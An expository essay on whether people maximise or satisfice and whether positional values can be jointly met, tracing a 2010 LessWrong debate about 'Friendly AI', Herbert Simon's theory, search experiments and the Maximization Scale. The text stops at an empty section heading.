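# Do people seek the best or settle for enough, and can their values be jointly satisfied?

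## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Economists and psychologists distinguish between maximising and satisficing. People maximise when they choose, or try to choose, the best option on some measure, such as the lowest fare or the highest salary. They satisfice when they accept an option because it is good enough, without seeking the best. How far people do each affects whether a single arrangement of the world could satisfy many people's values at once. Somebody has to go without if everyone wants as much as they can get, or wants to stand above everyone else, but if most people settle for some attainable amount, there may be an arrangement that leaves nearly everyone content.

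An exchange in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, brought the two questions together. Contributors were discussing "Friendly AI", a hypothetical machine that would give people what they value without changing what they value. One of them, Phil Goetz, argued that no such machine could succeed for everyone. He had been reading the memoirs of two Hollywood figures, George Hamilton and Bob Evans, because he thought people with enough money and fame to do anything show what humans want more clearly than people constrained by need and convention. Some of the people in these books liked having things. Others liked having status and used things to display it. Goetz wrote that they didn't care how long their yacht was as long as it was the longest. Giving everybody a Rolls-Royce would leave these people no better off, because it wouldn't raise their status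 relative to anyone else's.

Goetz called the second group's values "positional", a term he took from his commenters. He had first used men and women as labels for the two kinds of value, but dropped them when readers objected. He thought it would be hard for a machine to serve only non-positional values but impossible for it to serve positional ones, because it could hardly raise one person's status without lowering that of others by the same amount.

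The memoirs are weak evidence about people in general, and Goetz himself said he had done no study. Commenters pointed out that people who care unusually much about status are more likely to become celebrities, and that fame may change what a person wants. But the logical point doesn't depend on the memoirs. If some people value being on top for its own sake, no distribution of goods can put all of them there. How many people value rank this way, and how strongly, is an empirical question.

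One commenter in the thread rejected the argument's picture of human nature, writing that people are "maximizer-satisficers" rather than true maximisers: they look for the best mate they think they can get, not the best possible one. The commenter added that a mind which pursues one value to the exclusion of others is probably unhealthy, and that doing so is unlikely to be an evolutionarily stable strategy. In biology, this means a strategy that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace by natural selection. The commenter gave no data or model for the claim about mates or the claim about stability. Records of whom people court and marry are relevant to the first, and evolutionary game theory is relevant to the second. In a side dispute over whether status seekers are simply mistaken about what they need, Goetz objected that correcting people's values is different from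 satisfying them.

### Simon's idea

The word "satisficer" comes from Herbert Simon, an American who trained as a political scientist and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In 1955 Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out what a person would have to know and do in order to maximise. The person needs a list of the available options, a list of the outcomes that each option might lead to, and a number for how much each outcome is worth. On the commonest rule the person also needs the probability of each outcome given each option. For every option they multiply each outcome's worth by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the largest total:

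V(a) = Σ P(s given a) × V(s)

Here a is an option, s is an outcome, and V is worth. Simon thought these demands were severe. The chooser has to foresee every outcome exactly and judge, for any two outcomes, which is better or whether they are equally good. He found no evidence that people can or do perform such computations when a choice is at all complex.

Simon used chess to show how large the problem is. In the middle of a game, sixteen moves (eight by each player) can unfold in about 10^24 legal ways, too many for anyone to compare. But a player who needs only a good move, not the best one, can look for a position that is clearly won, find a move that might lead there, and check whether the opponent has an escape. Simon tried this on two positions and had to look at fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

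His other example was the sale of a house. The owner might regard any offer of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything lower as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call that boundary an aspiration level, the lowest level of an outcome that a person counts as good enough. If offers arrive one at a time and the owner takes the first that reaches this level, the owner is carrying out a satisficing search. This search replaces a fine-grained scale of worth with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory.

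Simon saw the objection that a seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory would still prefer $25,000. He gave two answers, without disputing that preference. First, the seller may never have both offers at once, and may have to accept or refuse each before the next one comes. Second, if each further dollar is worth less to the seller than the one before, a two-valued scale may be a fair approximation of what the money is really worth.

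Simon's 1955 paper describes satisficing without using the word. He introduced it a year later, combining "satisfy" and "suffice", when he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise. He acknowledged in 1955 that his proposals rested on "casual empiricism", and he did not claim that people always choose this way. The founding paper therefore offers a hypothesis about behaviour, along with a strong argument that optimising would require more thinking than people can do.

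The paper also bears on the dispute over values because it covers choices in which several things matter and have no common unit, as when a person compares jobs by salary, climate and prestige. Simon's rule was to set an aspiration level for each and accept an option that meets them all. He noticed that a group could use the same rule. If V_i is what an option gives to person i, and k_i is that person's aspiration level, then the option is satisfactory when V_i ≥ k_i for every i. Nobody has to decide how much gain for one person makes up for another's loss. However, Simon said plainly that such an option may not exist.

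The other part concerns where the aspiration level comes from. Simon suggested that it rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. As the level falls, some available option eventually becomes satisfactory. A more persistent person will look for new options before lowering the standard. This is sensible psychology, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that people's willingness to settle will end their conflicts. If everyone in a group ends up with enough, part of the reason may be that some of them came to expect less. And if everyone is easily satisfied this year, their aspiration levels may be higher next year. The commenter on LessWrong allowed for something similar, remarking that wider choice often makes people less happy now because it has raised what they think they should be able to get.

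Economists were slow to take this up. In his Nobel lecture of December 1978, Simon complained that most people who studied how decisions are actually made came from sociology, psychology and political science, and that economists as distinguished as Milton Friedman had put the subject outside economics.

### Three claims under one word

People who say that humans satisfice can mean three different things, and Simon's paper has material for each.

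The claim about search is that people examine options in turn and stop at one that is good enough. The claim about limits is that people fall short of the best because they lack the time, knowledge or computing power to find it. The claim about wants is that they are satiable, meaning that each is fully met at some level, after which more of the thing adds nothing.

A hungry woman in an unfamiliar town walks down the main street, passes two restaurants that look grim, and eats at the third. The claim about search describes what she did. The claim about limits explains why she did it. She didn't know about the excellent restaurant around the corner, and finding out would have taken her half an hour. Only the claim about wants is directly about what she values, and so about whether she would have preferred the excellent restaurant. To learn that, we would have to remove the need to search.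 Suppose a friend rings as she sits down and tells her that the place next door is better, charges the same and has a table free. If she gets up, she had settled for less than she wanted. If she stays because a better dinner would add nothing for her, her want was satiable and the third restaurant had met it.

A long search is also poor evidence that someone wants the best. A diner with a severe allergy may read every menu in town to find a safe dish, and be satisfied with any dish that is safe.

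Simon's example of a house seller shows that someone who seeks the best price can look like a satisficer. In an appendix, Simon worked out the acceptance price for a seller who wants the highest expected price and knows the chances of every future offer. On any day, the seller should accept an offer at least as high as the price the house can be expected to fetch if it stays unsold that day and the seller acts optimally afterwards. Suppose that one offer comes each day, that it is equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and that the house must be sold by the third day. On the third day the seller takes whatever comes, which is $16,000 on average. On the second day, the seller therefore turns down $14,000 and accepts $16,000 or $18,000. The expected price with two days left is ($16,000 + $16,000 + $18,000) / 3, or about $16,667, so on the first day the seller accepts only $18,000.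 An onlooker would see the seller take the first offer that meets a threshold, and lower that threshold as time runs out, just as a satisficer would.

*Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011), a blog essay, explains satisficing by the cost of search, since gathering more information may cost more than the whole decision is worth. This is presented as obvious for choosing a restaurant, less obvious for choosing a university, and perhaps unpersuasive where lives depend on the choice. If that is the explanation, satisficing may be only maximising with the cost of search included. One participant in the discussion of *In praise of maximizing*, a later LessWrong post, observed that a person can maximise a quantity that already includes the cost of thinking more. Simon's answer, which seems a good one, was that people do not in general know what another hour of search would cost or bring them.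 To sell optimally, a seller would need to know the full distribution of future offers, but real sellers start high, watch what comes in and adjust. Still, there is no sharp line between satisficing and maximising, and a participant in the same discussion thought pure cases of either were very hard to find outside contrived examples.

The argument over whether people seek the best or settle for enough has little bearing on whether their values conflict, because both sides describe how people look for what they want. A person can look lazily or thoroughly for something they could never have enough of.

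This brings out a weakness in the reply to Goetz. The commenter needed to support the claim about wants, but "the best mate they think they can get" describes limits. Econlib's short biography *Herbert Alexander Simon* describes satisficing in a similar way, as doing as well as one thinks is possible. Someone who takes the best partner on offer, and would leave for a better one tomorrow, still has an unmet want. Two such people who hope for the same partner are in conflict, however realistic they both are. The remark about not putting one value far above the rest comes closer to supporting the claim, since a person who cares about many things will often stop pressing for one of them when it starts to take too much away from another. But someone may weigh money, friendship and rank evenly and still want more of all three without end.

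### Rank, and what people can gain together

A positional value depends on how one's share ranks against other people's. Two neighbours might each own a ten-metre boat. If one of them values hers for the sailing, she loses nothing when the other buys a twelve-metre boat. But if she values having a boat as long as any in the harbour, she loses that, although her own boat has not changed.

Game theorists call a situation zero-sum if one party's gain is always another's equal loss, as when two friends bet ten dollars on a coin toss. A situation is positive-sum if everyone can gain together, as when a gardener with too many tomatoes swaps some for a neighbour's spare eggs. Ribbonfarm's *Winning Is for Losers* (2017), an essay against treating life as a contest, describes zero-sum games as purely adversarial and recommends baking pies instead. But a comment under *All is fair in love and war*,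 a LessWrong post on zero-sum games in life, points out that even if people work together to enlarge the pie, the question of who gets which slice stays as pressing as before. Trading tomatoes for eggs leaves both neighbours better off at many different rates of exchange, and each would prefer a different one.

The two distinctions are independent, so a positional want can be satiable and an ordinary want endless. A person may want more and more comfort for its own sake, regardless of what the neighbours have. Such people never have enough, but growth can make all of them better off at the same time. Another person may care about rank but be satisfied with a modest one. Suppose ten people are ranked in a strict order. If each wants to be first, one succeeds. If each wants only to be in the top half, five do, and if each wants only not to be last, nine do. In this example, a modest aspiration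 level greatly reduces the conflict over rank but doesn't quite remove it.

Several people in the 2010 thread proposed another solution, having more than one status ladder. An admired pianist, an admired engineer and an admired chef can each rank high in the field they care about. This works to the extent that people care about different ladders and don't rank the ladders themselves.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

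Laboratory experiments are most useful for testing the claims about search and limits, because an experimenter can see exactly when a person stops looking and can change the time allowed, the number of options or the price of seeing another option. If people get closer to the best option when looking becomes cheaper, then limits explain part of why they stopped earlier before. Experiments are less useful for studying what people want, since the usual reward is a small sum of money and almost anyone can use a little more.

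Questionnaires on decision habits record what people believe about their own searching and standards. The wording of each item matters because a person can have high standards without always wanting more. Someone who agrees with "I am never content with second best" may not agree with "I keep looking for something better." Surveys that ask how much money, or how long a life, a person would want test the claim about wants directly. They can also ask whether the answer depends on what other people have, which is the test for positional value. Their weakness is that respondents don't have to give anything up for what they say they want.

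Field records of partners, jobs and earnings show choices with real stakes, but they don't separate what people wanted from what they could get. A worker who stays in the same job for twenty years may find it good enough, or may never have had a better offer. To tell which, a researcher has to find a time when a better option opened up and see whether the worker took it.

Biology gives the most direct evidence about a want when it can identify the process that switches it off, as drinking switches off thirst. Whether a similar process ends the desire for money or esteem needs separate evidence. Evolutionary game theory is relevant to the commenter's claim about stability because it can show which rules of choice would survive competition under stated payoffs. If satisficing search survived in such a model, it would be less surprising that people search that way, but the model wouldn't show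 whether they would take more if it were offered for nothing.

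## Laboratory experiments on search and choice

An experimenter who watches people search can see when they stop, but not why. Suppose a man is collecting offers for an old piano. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, each new offer costs him $2 in phone calls, and he can go back to any buyer he has already spoken to. Say his best offer so far is r. The next offer beats it with probability (100 − r)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more call is the product of the two:

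(100 − r)² / 200

If he is maximising the money he has left after paying for the calls, he should keep calling while the expected gain from another call is more than $2. If his best offer is $70, another call is worth $4.50 and he should make it. If his best offer is $90, another call is worth only 50 cents and he should stop. The gain equals the cost when (100 − r)² = 400, which gives r = 80. His neighbour, who is also selling a piano, is satisficing. He thinks $80 is enough and takes the first offer that reaches it. If the two men receive the same offers, they will always stop at the same one.

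The maximiser and his neighbour behave differently when the cost of a call changes. At $8 a call, the maximiser solves (100 − r)² = 1,600 and accepts $60 or more. The neighbour, if his aspiration level is fixed, still holds out for $80. He needs five calls on average, which cost him $40. After search costs, he makes about $50 on average, compared with about $60 for the maximiser. So an experimenter can raise the cost of searching and see whether people's cutoffs fall.

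But a falling cutoff doesn't prove that someone is maximising, because Simon expected aspiration levels to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, treats this adjustment as part of the definition of satisficing. The neighbour might make six expensive calls, get discouraged and decide that $60 would do. The maximiser, who knows the odds, lowers the cutoff to exactly $60 before making any calls, while the neighbour lowers his after disappointments and by no particular amount.

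Changing the number of buyers gives a second test. The maximiser's cutoff is $80 whether ten buyers remain or forty. Since he can always go back to an earlier offer, he only needs to consider whether the next call will pay for itself, and once it won't, no later call will either. (Simon's house seller had to lower the threshold as time ran out because refused offers were no longer available.) The neighbour has no such reason to ignore the length of the list, and might well expect more if it has forty names.

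Satisficing and optimising lead to the same choice when the aspiration level is so high that only the best option meets it. If the offers are $30, $55 and $90, a seller who insists on $80 will end up with the best one. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, describe optimising as the special case of satisficing in which the aspiration level lies between the best option and the second best.

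### What final choices leave out

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. If a woman takes one job when another was open to her, they infer that she prefers the first. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that this inference holds only if she knew about both jobs. If she hadn't finished looking, she may have taken the first only because she was unaware of a better one.

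The problem is worse when people search in a fixed order. In a canteen that always sets out soup, curry, salad and pie in that order, a man who finds only curry and pie acceptable might take the first acceptable dish he reaches, or the last dish on the counter if none is acceptable. Dishes sometimes sell out, so over a month an observer sees him choose from many different menus. He takes curry whenever it is available, pie when there is no curry, salad when only soup and salad are left, and soup when there is nothing else. A man who ranked the dishes curry, pie, salad, soup and always chose the best would leave the same record. Yet the first man may prefer pie to curry and miss it only because he stops at the curry. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant studied this sort of choice from lists in 2006.

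A diner who would accept either pie or curry, and takes whichever he notices first, will switch from curry to pie if the canteen moves the pie to the front. His preferences will appear to have reversed. But an observer who doesn't know the order in which he looked can't learn much from the switch, because any choice fits the hypothesis that he found every dish acceptable and took the first one he noticed. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) therefore say in *Search and Satisficing* that satisficing has testable implications for final choices only if we assume that the order of search never changes.

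Experiments can test for satisficing by recording the search as well as the choice. Dean's lecture slides, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (2017), give two predictions that such records can test. A satisficer who hasn't looked at everything should choose the last option examined, because finding it ended the search. The likelihood of stopping should also rise with the value of the best option seen so far.

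### Whether everyone maximises something

Some people think no experiment could find a person who isn't maximising, because any behaviour maximises something. Jobst Heitzig met this objection after he proposed building artificial agents that do not optimise, in an online post called *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (last updated in 2024). One commenter replied that the idea of an agent that optimises nothing is incoherent. The commenter argued that if an agent never makes a circle of trades that leaves it poorer than it began, then some mathematical function describes its goals, and the useful question is which function it maximises.

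Heitzig replied that finding such a function is trivial. Take any rule P that turns a situation x into an action P(x), and define

f(x, y) = 1 if y = P(x), and 0 otherwise

The function f is built afterwards from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so that the action P(x) always gives f its highest value. Anyone who follows the rule therefore "maximises" f. This is true of the man in the canteen, and would be true of a man who chose his lunch by the day of the week. Heitzig uses "maximisation" for an activity in which someone starts with a function, searches for its highest point, and so arrives at an answer. Someone can act exactly as a maximiser of some function would without doing any of this.

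Another commenter said people imperfectly maximise the future reward they expect, as judged by a reward function in the brain that keeps changing. Heitzig asked for evidence that the brain has such a function, and said psychologists he had consulted doubted it. He suspected the theory could not be tested.

Heitzig seems to me right about the logic, but it doesn't follow that people are not maximisers.

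The objection fails because it doesn't specify in advance which function is being maximised. A hypothesis that specifies the function is worth testing because it can be wrong. For example, if the piano seller maximises the price minus the cost of the calls, his cutoff should be $80 when a call costs $2 and $60 when it costs $8.

### Prizes written out as sums

Caplin and colleagues tested a hypothesis of this kind on students at New York University. Each option was a sum of money spelled out in words, in the style of "nine minus four plus six minus two", so students had to calculate its value. A screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, each with either three or seven additions and subtractions. Prizes went up to $35, with small ones common and large ones rare, and the instructions included a graph of the distribution.

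In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. The experimenters paid each student a $10 fee plus the value of the options chosen in two rounds drawn at random, about $32 in total for an hour's work. The students missed the best option in almost 38 per cent of rounds and gave up $3.12 a round on average. With 40 options and seven operations, they missed it in 65 per cent of rounds.

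To find out why, the experimenters ran a second version with 76 students and 1,066 rounds. Students could change their selection whenever they liked during a two-minute round. The computer then picked a moment from the round at random and counted the option the student had selected at that moment. Students therefore did best by always keeping the best option they had found so far selected, and 58 of the 76 said they had done so. The sequence of selections was a partial record of each search.

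Students who worked out one option at a time and kept the better one should have switched only to larger prizes. For almost 70 per cent of students, more than nine in ten switches were to a larger prize. Caplin and colleagues compared every student with simulated students who switched at random, and 68 of the 76 clearly did better. They then looked for a cutoff in each condition below which these 68 students kept searching and above which they stopped.

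| Options on screen | Operations per option | Rounds in which students missed the best | Estimated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 |

The cutoffs correctly described about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78 per cent when they were long, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two rival explanations fit less well. Students who came across a large prize first stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took longest, which counts against the idea that students searched for a set time and took the best prize they had found. Students also rarely switched to smaller prizes, which counts against the idea that they looked at every option and made mistakes in arithmetic, because errors large enough to explain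 the missed prizes would have produced many such switches.

The order of search mattered too. About half the students worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom.

So most of the students had a cutoff. Whether it was a maximiser's cutoff is a separate matter, and Caplin and colleagues worked out what a maximiser would have done. Their condition is the piano seller's, generalised to any distribution of prizes F:

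∫ (z − r) dF(z) = κ / q, taken over all prizes z above r

Here κ is the effort of spending a moment on an option, and q is the chance that a moment is enough to work out its value. Longer sums lower q, which lowers the best cutoff, and the students' cutoffs did fall when the sums were longer. So far, the students seem to be maximising while taking their effort into account.

But the students' cutoffs rose steeply with the number of options, which doesn't appear in the formula. If the students valued each dollar at face value, a cutoff of $9.54 would be best for someone who would pay about 36 cents to avoid working out a short sum, and a cutoff of $15.54 would be best for someone who would pay about 8 cents. The sums were equally hard in both conditions, and only the length of the list differed.

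A maximiser would also have lowered the cutoff during a round, because the computer became less and less likely to pick a later moment and further searching was therefore worth less. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this. The students' cutoffs were somewhat lower than in the first experiment in four of the six conditions, but a maximiser would have lowered them in all six. Caplin and colleagues concluded that the students may have been using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, much as Simon proposed, without adjusting it to each one.

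This is good evidence against exact maximising with a constant cost per look. The students had seen the graph, so ignorance of the odds can't explain it, though they may not have been able to turn the graph into a cutoff. According to Wall, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that stopping when the costs of search exceed its benefits can demand more knowledge and calculation than maximising without any limits. The evidence for satisficing is less exact. Cutoffs that rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are hard to identify fit Simon's account of aspiration levels, but Simon didn't specify how far they should move, so these results could not easily have contradicted his account.

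### Snacks in three seconds

*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which looking at options took almost no effort. The researchers asked 41 students at the California Institute of Technology to fast for three hours, then had them rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5. Each student next saw 75 screens of 4, 9 or 16 snacks and had three seconds to choose from each. At the end, one screen was drawn at random, and the student could eat the snack chosen on it but no other food for half an hour. A student who had failed to choose in time on that screen lost $3. A camera recorded where the student was looking 50 times a second.

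The students were good at choosing among the snacks they had looked at. They chose the highest-rated one 76 per cent of the time when the screen showed 4 snacks and 69 per cent when it showed 16. Choosing at random among the snacks they had seen would have given 30 and 18 per cent. Their most common difficulty seems to have been memory. They chose the best snack 83 per cent of the time if it was the last new one they had looked at, but only 38 per cent if they had looked at four others since.

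Reutskaja and colleagues compared three rules for when people stop looking at snacks and choose one. Under the first, people look at as many snacks as time allows and take the best, so they should almost never stop early and nearly always stop once time is short. Under the second, satisficing, people stop as soon as they see a snack above some rating, so the chance of stopping should jump from about zero to 100 per cent at that rating. Instead of jumping, the chance of stopping rose gradually with both the number of snacks seen and the rating of the snack in view. The data fitted the third rule, a hybrid in which people become more likely to stop as time passes and as the best snack so far gets better, and then go back to the best one they remember.

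A gradual rise in the chance of stopping doesn't rule out satisficing. If one student stops at a rating of 2 and another at 4, their average rises gradually even though each has a sharp cutoff. However, in the first two seconds, before anyone had run out of time, the chance of stopping never passed 50 per cent even for the highest-rated snacks, so students who had just seen something they liked very much usually kept looking. This counts against satisficing search, at least when another look takes a third of a second.

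Taken with the prizes, it suggests that the same people may search differently depending on what searching costs. *A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) summarises a similar theoretical result by the economist Charles Manski. He found that people should take the first option they meet if deliberating is very costly, satisfice if it is moderately costly, and optimise if it costs next to nothing.

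### Wine, one bottle at a time

Sandorf and colleagues asked members of the British public to make hypothetical purchases of wine, choosing among bottles described by attributes such as price, grape and country. Three groups saw three, six and nine bottles at once, respectively. A fourth group, 424 people who made 3,691 choices, started with no bottles in view and clicked a button to reveal each one, up to nine. They could stop at any point and choose a bottle they had revealed or buy none.

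Clicking took almost no effort, yet participants revealed all nine bottles in only 8 per cent of choices. In almost 60 per cent of choices they took the last option they had revealed while others remained hidden, as a satisficer would. But about half of these were decisions to buy nothing, made without revealing any wine. These people may have been content to go without, or may not have felt like clicking. In the rest, a little over a quarter of all choices, participants revealed some of the bottles and took the last one they saw.

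Sandorf and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the choices. In the model a person takes the first bottle whose worth v exceeds a threshold τ, with some randomness, so that the chance of finding a given bottle satisfactory is

1 / (1 + exp(τ − v))

If no bottle is satisfactory, the person compares them all and takes the best. In this model, people with a very low threshold take the first bottle they see, and people with a very high one always compare them all.

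For the three groups who saw all the bottles together, adding the threshold to a standard model of maximising barely improved its fit once that model accounted for people's tendency to choose bottles further to the left. The improvement was clear, though still small, for the group who revealed bottles one by one and whose search order was therefore known.

Simulations show that a poor result for satisficing in ordinary data is weak evidence against it. The researchers simulated shoppers who took the first satisfactory option and maximised only when they found none. Even so, adding a satisficing threshold to a model of maximising raised the share of correctly predicted choices by at most 1.8 percentage points with two options and 7.6 with fifty. A model of maximising can therefore predict the choices of satisficers nearly as well as the true model does. This is a form of the canteen problem,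 and it affects most of the data economists have.

People may also keep looking after they have found something good enough. Sandorf and colleagues attribute this finding to *A Satisficing Choice Model*, in which Stüttgen and colleagues tracked shoppers' search and choice together and suggested that people may keep looking to confirm their choice. If so, Dean's first prediction is too strict, and a test based on it will miss some satisficers, because someone who looks at two more bottles for reassurance isn't necessarily seeking a better one.

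### Switching under gains and losses

In all these tasks people could see or uncover what an option was worth, but in others they have to learn it by trying. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, reanalysed the choices of 198 people who each worked through 12 problems. Each problem had two buttons, one with a certain payoff and one with a risky payoff, and people chose between them 100 times. They saw what they got after each press, and every press counted towards their earnings. Lejarraga and Hertwig took switching between buttons as a sign of exploring.

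People switched between buttons more often when the buttons produced losses than when they produced gains. This was true of 63 per cent of individuals, while 35 per cent did the reverse. Once the researchers accounted for whether a problem involved gains or losses, its average payoff explained nothing further. People who explored more in this way under losses did not avoid losses more in other choice problems.

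Satisficing would lead us to expect the study's main result, although the study wasn't a test of it. If people aspire not to lose money, a button that only loses can never satisfy them, so they always have a reason to try the other one. If they only compared the two buttons, they would have no reason to care whether both sets of payoffs were above or below zero. Lejarraga and Hertwig started from a different idea, that losses make people pay closer attention, which also fits the result. The extra switching was concentrated in the early presses and had reversed by about the sixtieth. For satisficing to explain this, people would have had to lower their aspirations as they learned that losses were unavoidable.

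Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's formula for such a chooser scores each option by multiplying the number of times the chooser has tried it by its average payoff minus the aspiration level. Suppose one slot machine has paid out on 8 of 20 tries and another on 3 of 5, for averages of 0.4 and 0.6. If the aspiration level is 0.7, both machines fall short. Their scores are 20 × (−0.3) = −6 and 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5, so the chooser tries the less familiar machine. If the aspiration level is 0.3, both are good enough. Their scores are 20 × 0.1 = 2 and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the chooser stays with the familiar machine even though the other has a higher average. Someone who simply follows the higher average would choose the less familiar machine in both cases, so only the second case would distinguish the two choosers.

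Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, have since simulated choices in which no machine can reach the aspiration level. The chooser never settles, and does better if it adjusts the level in light of its results. They also predict that the chooser's estimate of an abandoned option will drift towards the aspiration level, so that someone with high hopes will come to think better of an option that once disappointed them. An experiment could test this. All of their choosers were computer programs, however, so the results don't show whether people use the rule.

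### Why a cutoff is not a limit on wanting

In these experiments, the experimenter knows what each option is worth, or has asked the participants, and so can tell whether someone missed the best option, by how much, and which options they had looked at. The results support part of what the commenter on LessWrong said about "maximizer-satisficers". People often stop at something good enough, especially when looking takes effort, and they often pick the best of what they have seen.

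These experiments provide very little evidence on whether people's wants are satiable. The New York students stopped at around $6 in one condition and around $16 in another. If those amounts had been enough to content them, the length of the list would not have changed where they stopped. More direct evidence comes from a footnote, where Caplin and colleagues explain that they wrote the sums in words because students had made hardly any mistakes when the options were purely numerical. When the largest prize was easy enough to find, students almost always took it.

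Experiments with cash prizes were unlikely to reveal satiety, because a prize rarely leaves people wanting no more money. Food can satisfy hunger, but Reutskaja and colleagues had their students fast beforehand and gave them only one snack, so that they would still want it. None of these tasks let people see what others had received, so they don't show how much people care about rank.

The small stakes limit what the experiments show even about search. Suppose the man with the piano were selling something for which offers ranged evenly from $0 to $100,000, while a call still cost $2. A maximiser would refuse anything below about $99,370 and expect to make around 160 calls. A satisficer might settle for $80,000. There was no difference between them for the piano, but here it would be very large, and few laboratories could afford to test for it. People choosing a job or a partner are closer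 to this case than to the piano.

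## Questionnaires that sort people into maximisers and satisficers

Simon thought everyone satisfices. Psychologists later asked whether some people try harder than others to find the best option. They used questionnaires, which, unlike experiments, can cover jobs, partners and clothes in one sitting.

*Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) introduced the Maximization Scale, a questionnaire that most later researchers have used or criticised. People rate 13 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), and their score is the average. High scorers count as maximisers and low scorers as satisficers.

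The statements fall roughly into three groups. Some are about searching for alternatives, such as checking other radio stations while fairly satisfied with the one playing, or watching for better jobs no matter how satisfying the current one is. Others are about difficulty deciding, such as when renting a video or buying a present for a friend. The rest are about high standards, such as "I never settle for second best."

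The radio statement comes close to defining a maximiser, because someone who agrees with it keeps looking after finding something good enough. Other statements are less clearly about maximising. A man who agrees that he has a hard time finding clothes he loves may be searching for the perfect shirt, or he may have trouble finding clothes that fit.

### What the scores go with

In all, 1,747 people answered the questionnaire: 655 psychology students at three universities, 752 health workers (mostly nurses) at a seminar, 220 people at a railway station and 120 people waiting in a courthouse to hear whether they would serve on a jury. Many of them also filled in established questionnaires on happiness and depression.

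People with higher maximising scores reported more regret (a correlation of 0.52), more depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. So differences in maximising scores went with about 12 per cent of the variation in depression and 6 per cent in happiness. The correlation with happiness was only −0.10 among 401 students in Vancouver.

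The correlation with regret is larger, but part of it may come from similar wording. Someone who agrees with the Maximization Scale's statement about trying to imagine every other possibility when choosing is likely to agree with the regret scale's statement about wondering afterwards how the other possibilities would have turned out. Schwartz and colleagues analysed which statements people tended to answer alike and found that two of the 13 maximising statements were grouped partly with the regret statements.

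The scores are fairly stable. In a follow-up study, 102 undergraduates completed the scale four times over nine months, and their first scores correlated between 0.73 and 0.82 with their later ones. This is good evidence that differences between students last at least an academic year.

We can learn less from these scores about whether people in general maximise. The average was 3.88, just below the middle of the scale, but it depends on which statements the researchers chose. If they had replaced the statement about renting videos with one about choosing a surgeon, the average would probably have risen even if nobody's habits had changed. Scores ranged from 1.15 to 6.62 without separating people into two kinds, and Schwartz and colleagues said plainly that people differ by degree. They added that nobody maximises in everything, and doubted, for example, that anyone looks for the prettiest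 stamp to put on a tax return.

### Graduates looking for jobs

*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006), the best-known study using the scale, followed students through their search for a first job. In November 2001, 548 students from 11 colleges and universities, most of them final-year undergraduates, rated 11 of the statements, this time from 1 to 9. About 70 per cent answered further questions in February, when they were applying and interviewing for jobs, and 56 per cent did so in May, when they were accepting offers. Many had not yet accepted a job by May, so the analysis of salaries covers only about 120 people.

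| | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted job (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Bad feelings about the search, November (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Bad feelings about the search or new job, May (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

The half who scored higher for maximising earned 20 per cent more but were less satisfied with their jobs. The difference in satisfaction was modest, about a third of the typical spread within each half. Both halves were well above the middle of the satisfaction scale, so even the maximisers were mostly pleased.

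Maximisers still earned more after Iyengar and colleagues adjusted for grades, university quality, sex, age and subject, with each extra point on the scale associated with $2,630 more in salary. They did not get significantly more interviews or offers. They relied more on careers offices, published company rankings, family advice and comparisons with other students, and this accounted for part of the difference in pay.

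Someone who consults rankings of companies may also care more about salary. If so, some of the lower earners may have got what they wanted. A student who turns down a job at a bank to work at a museum hasn't necessarily settled for less than she wanted.

The maximisers may also have had good reasons to be less satisfied. Iyengar and colleagues took salary into account, but they didn't measure working conditions or prospects, and they asked about satisfaction before the students had started work. A better-paid job with longer hours could reasonably please someone less.

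An earlier experiment by Schwartz and colleagues avoids some of this difficulty, because only money was at stake. Seven weeks after filling in the scale, 84 students played a bargaining game on a computer. In each round a student had between $8 and $15 to divide and offered part of it to a simulated partner. The instructions said that the partner's replies were based on those of earlier human players, but the smallest offer it would accept varied more or less at random, between 13 and 57 per cent of the sum. The student kept the rest if the partner accepted, and neither got anything if it refused. The students knew they might be paid for a round.

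Students with higher maximising scores were less satisfied when the partner accepted their offer (a correlation of −0.31), but about as dissatisfied as everyone else when the partner refused. One possible reason is that they suspected a smaller offer would have worked. However, if regret over generous offers were the cause, they should have been more dissatisfied in rounds where the computer told them the smallest offer the partner would have accepted, and they were not.

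### Which part goes with unhappiness

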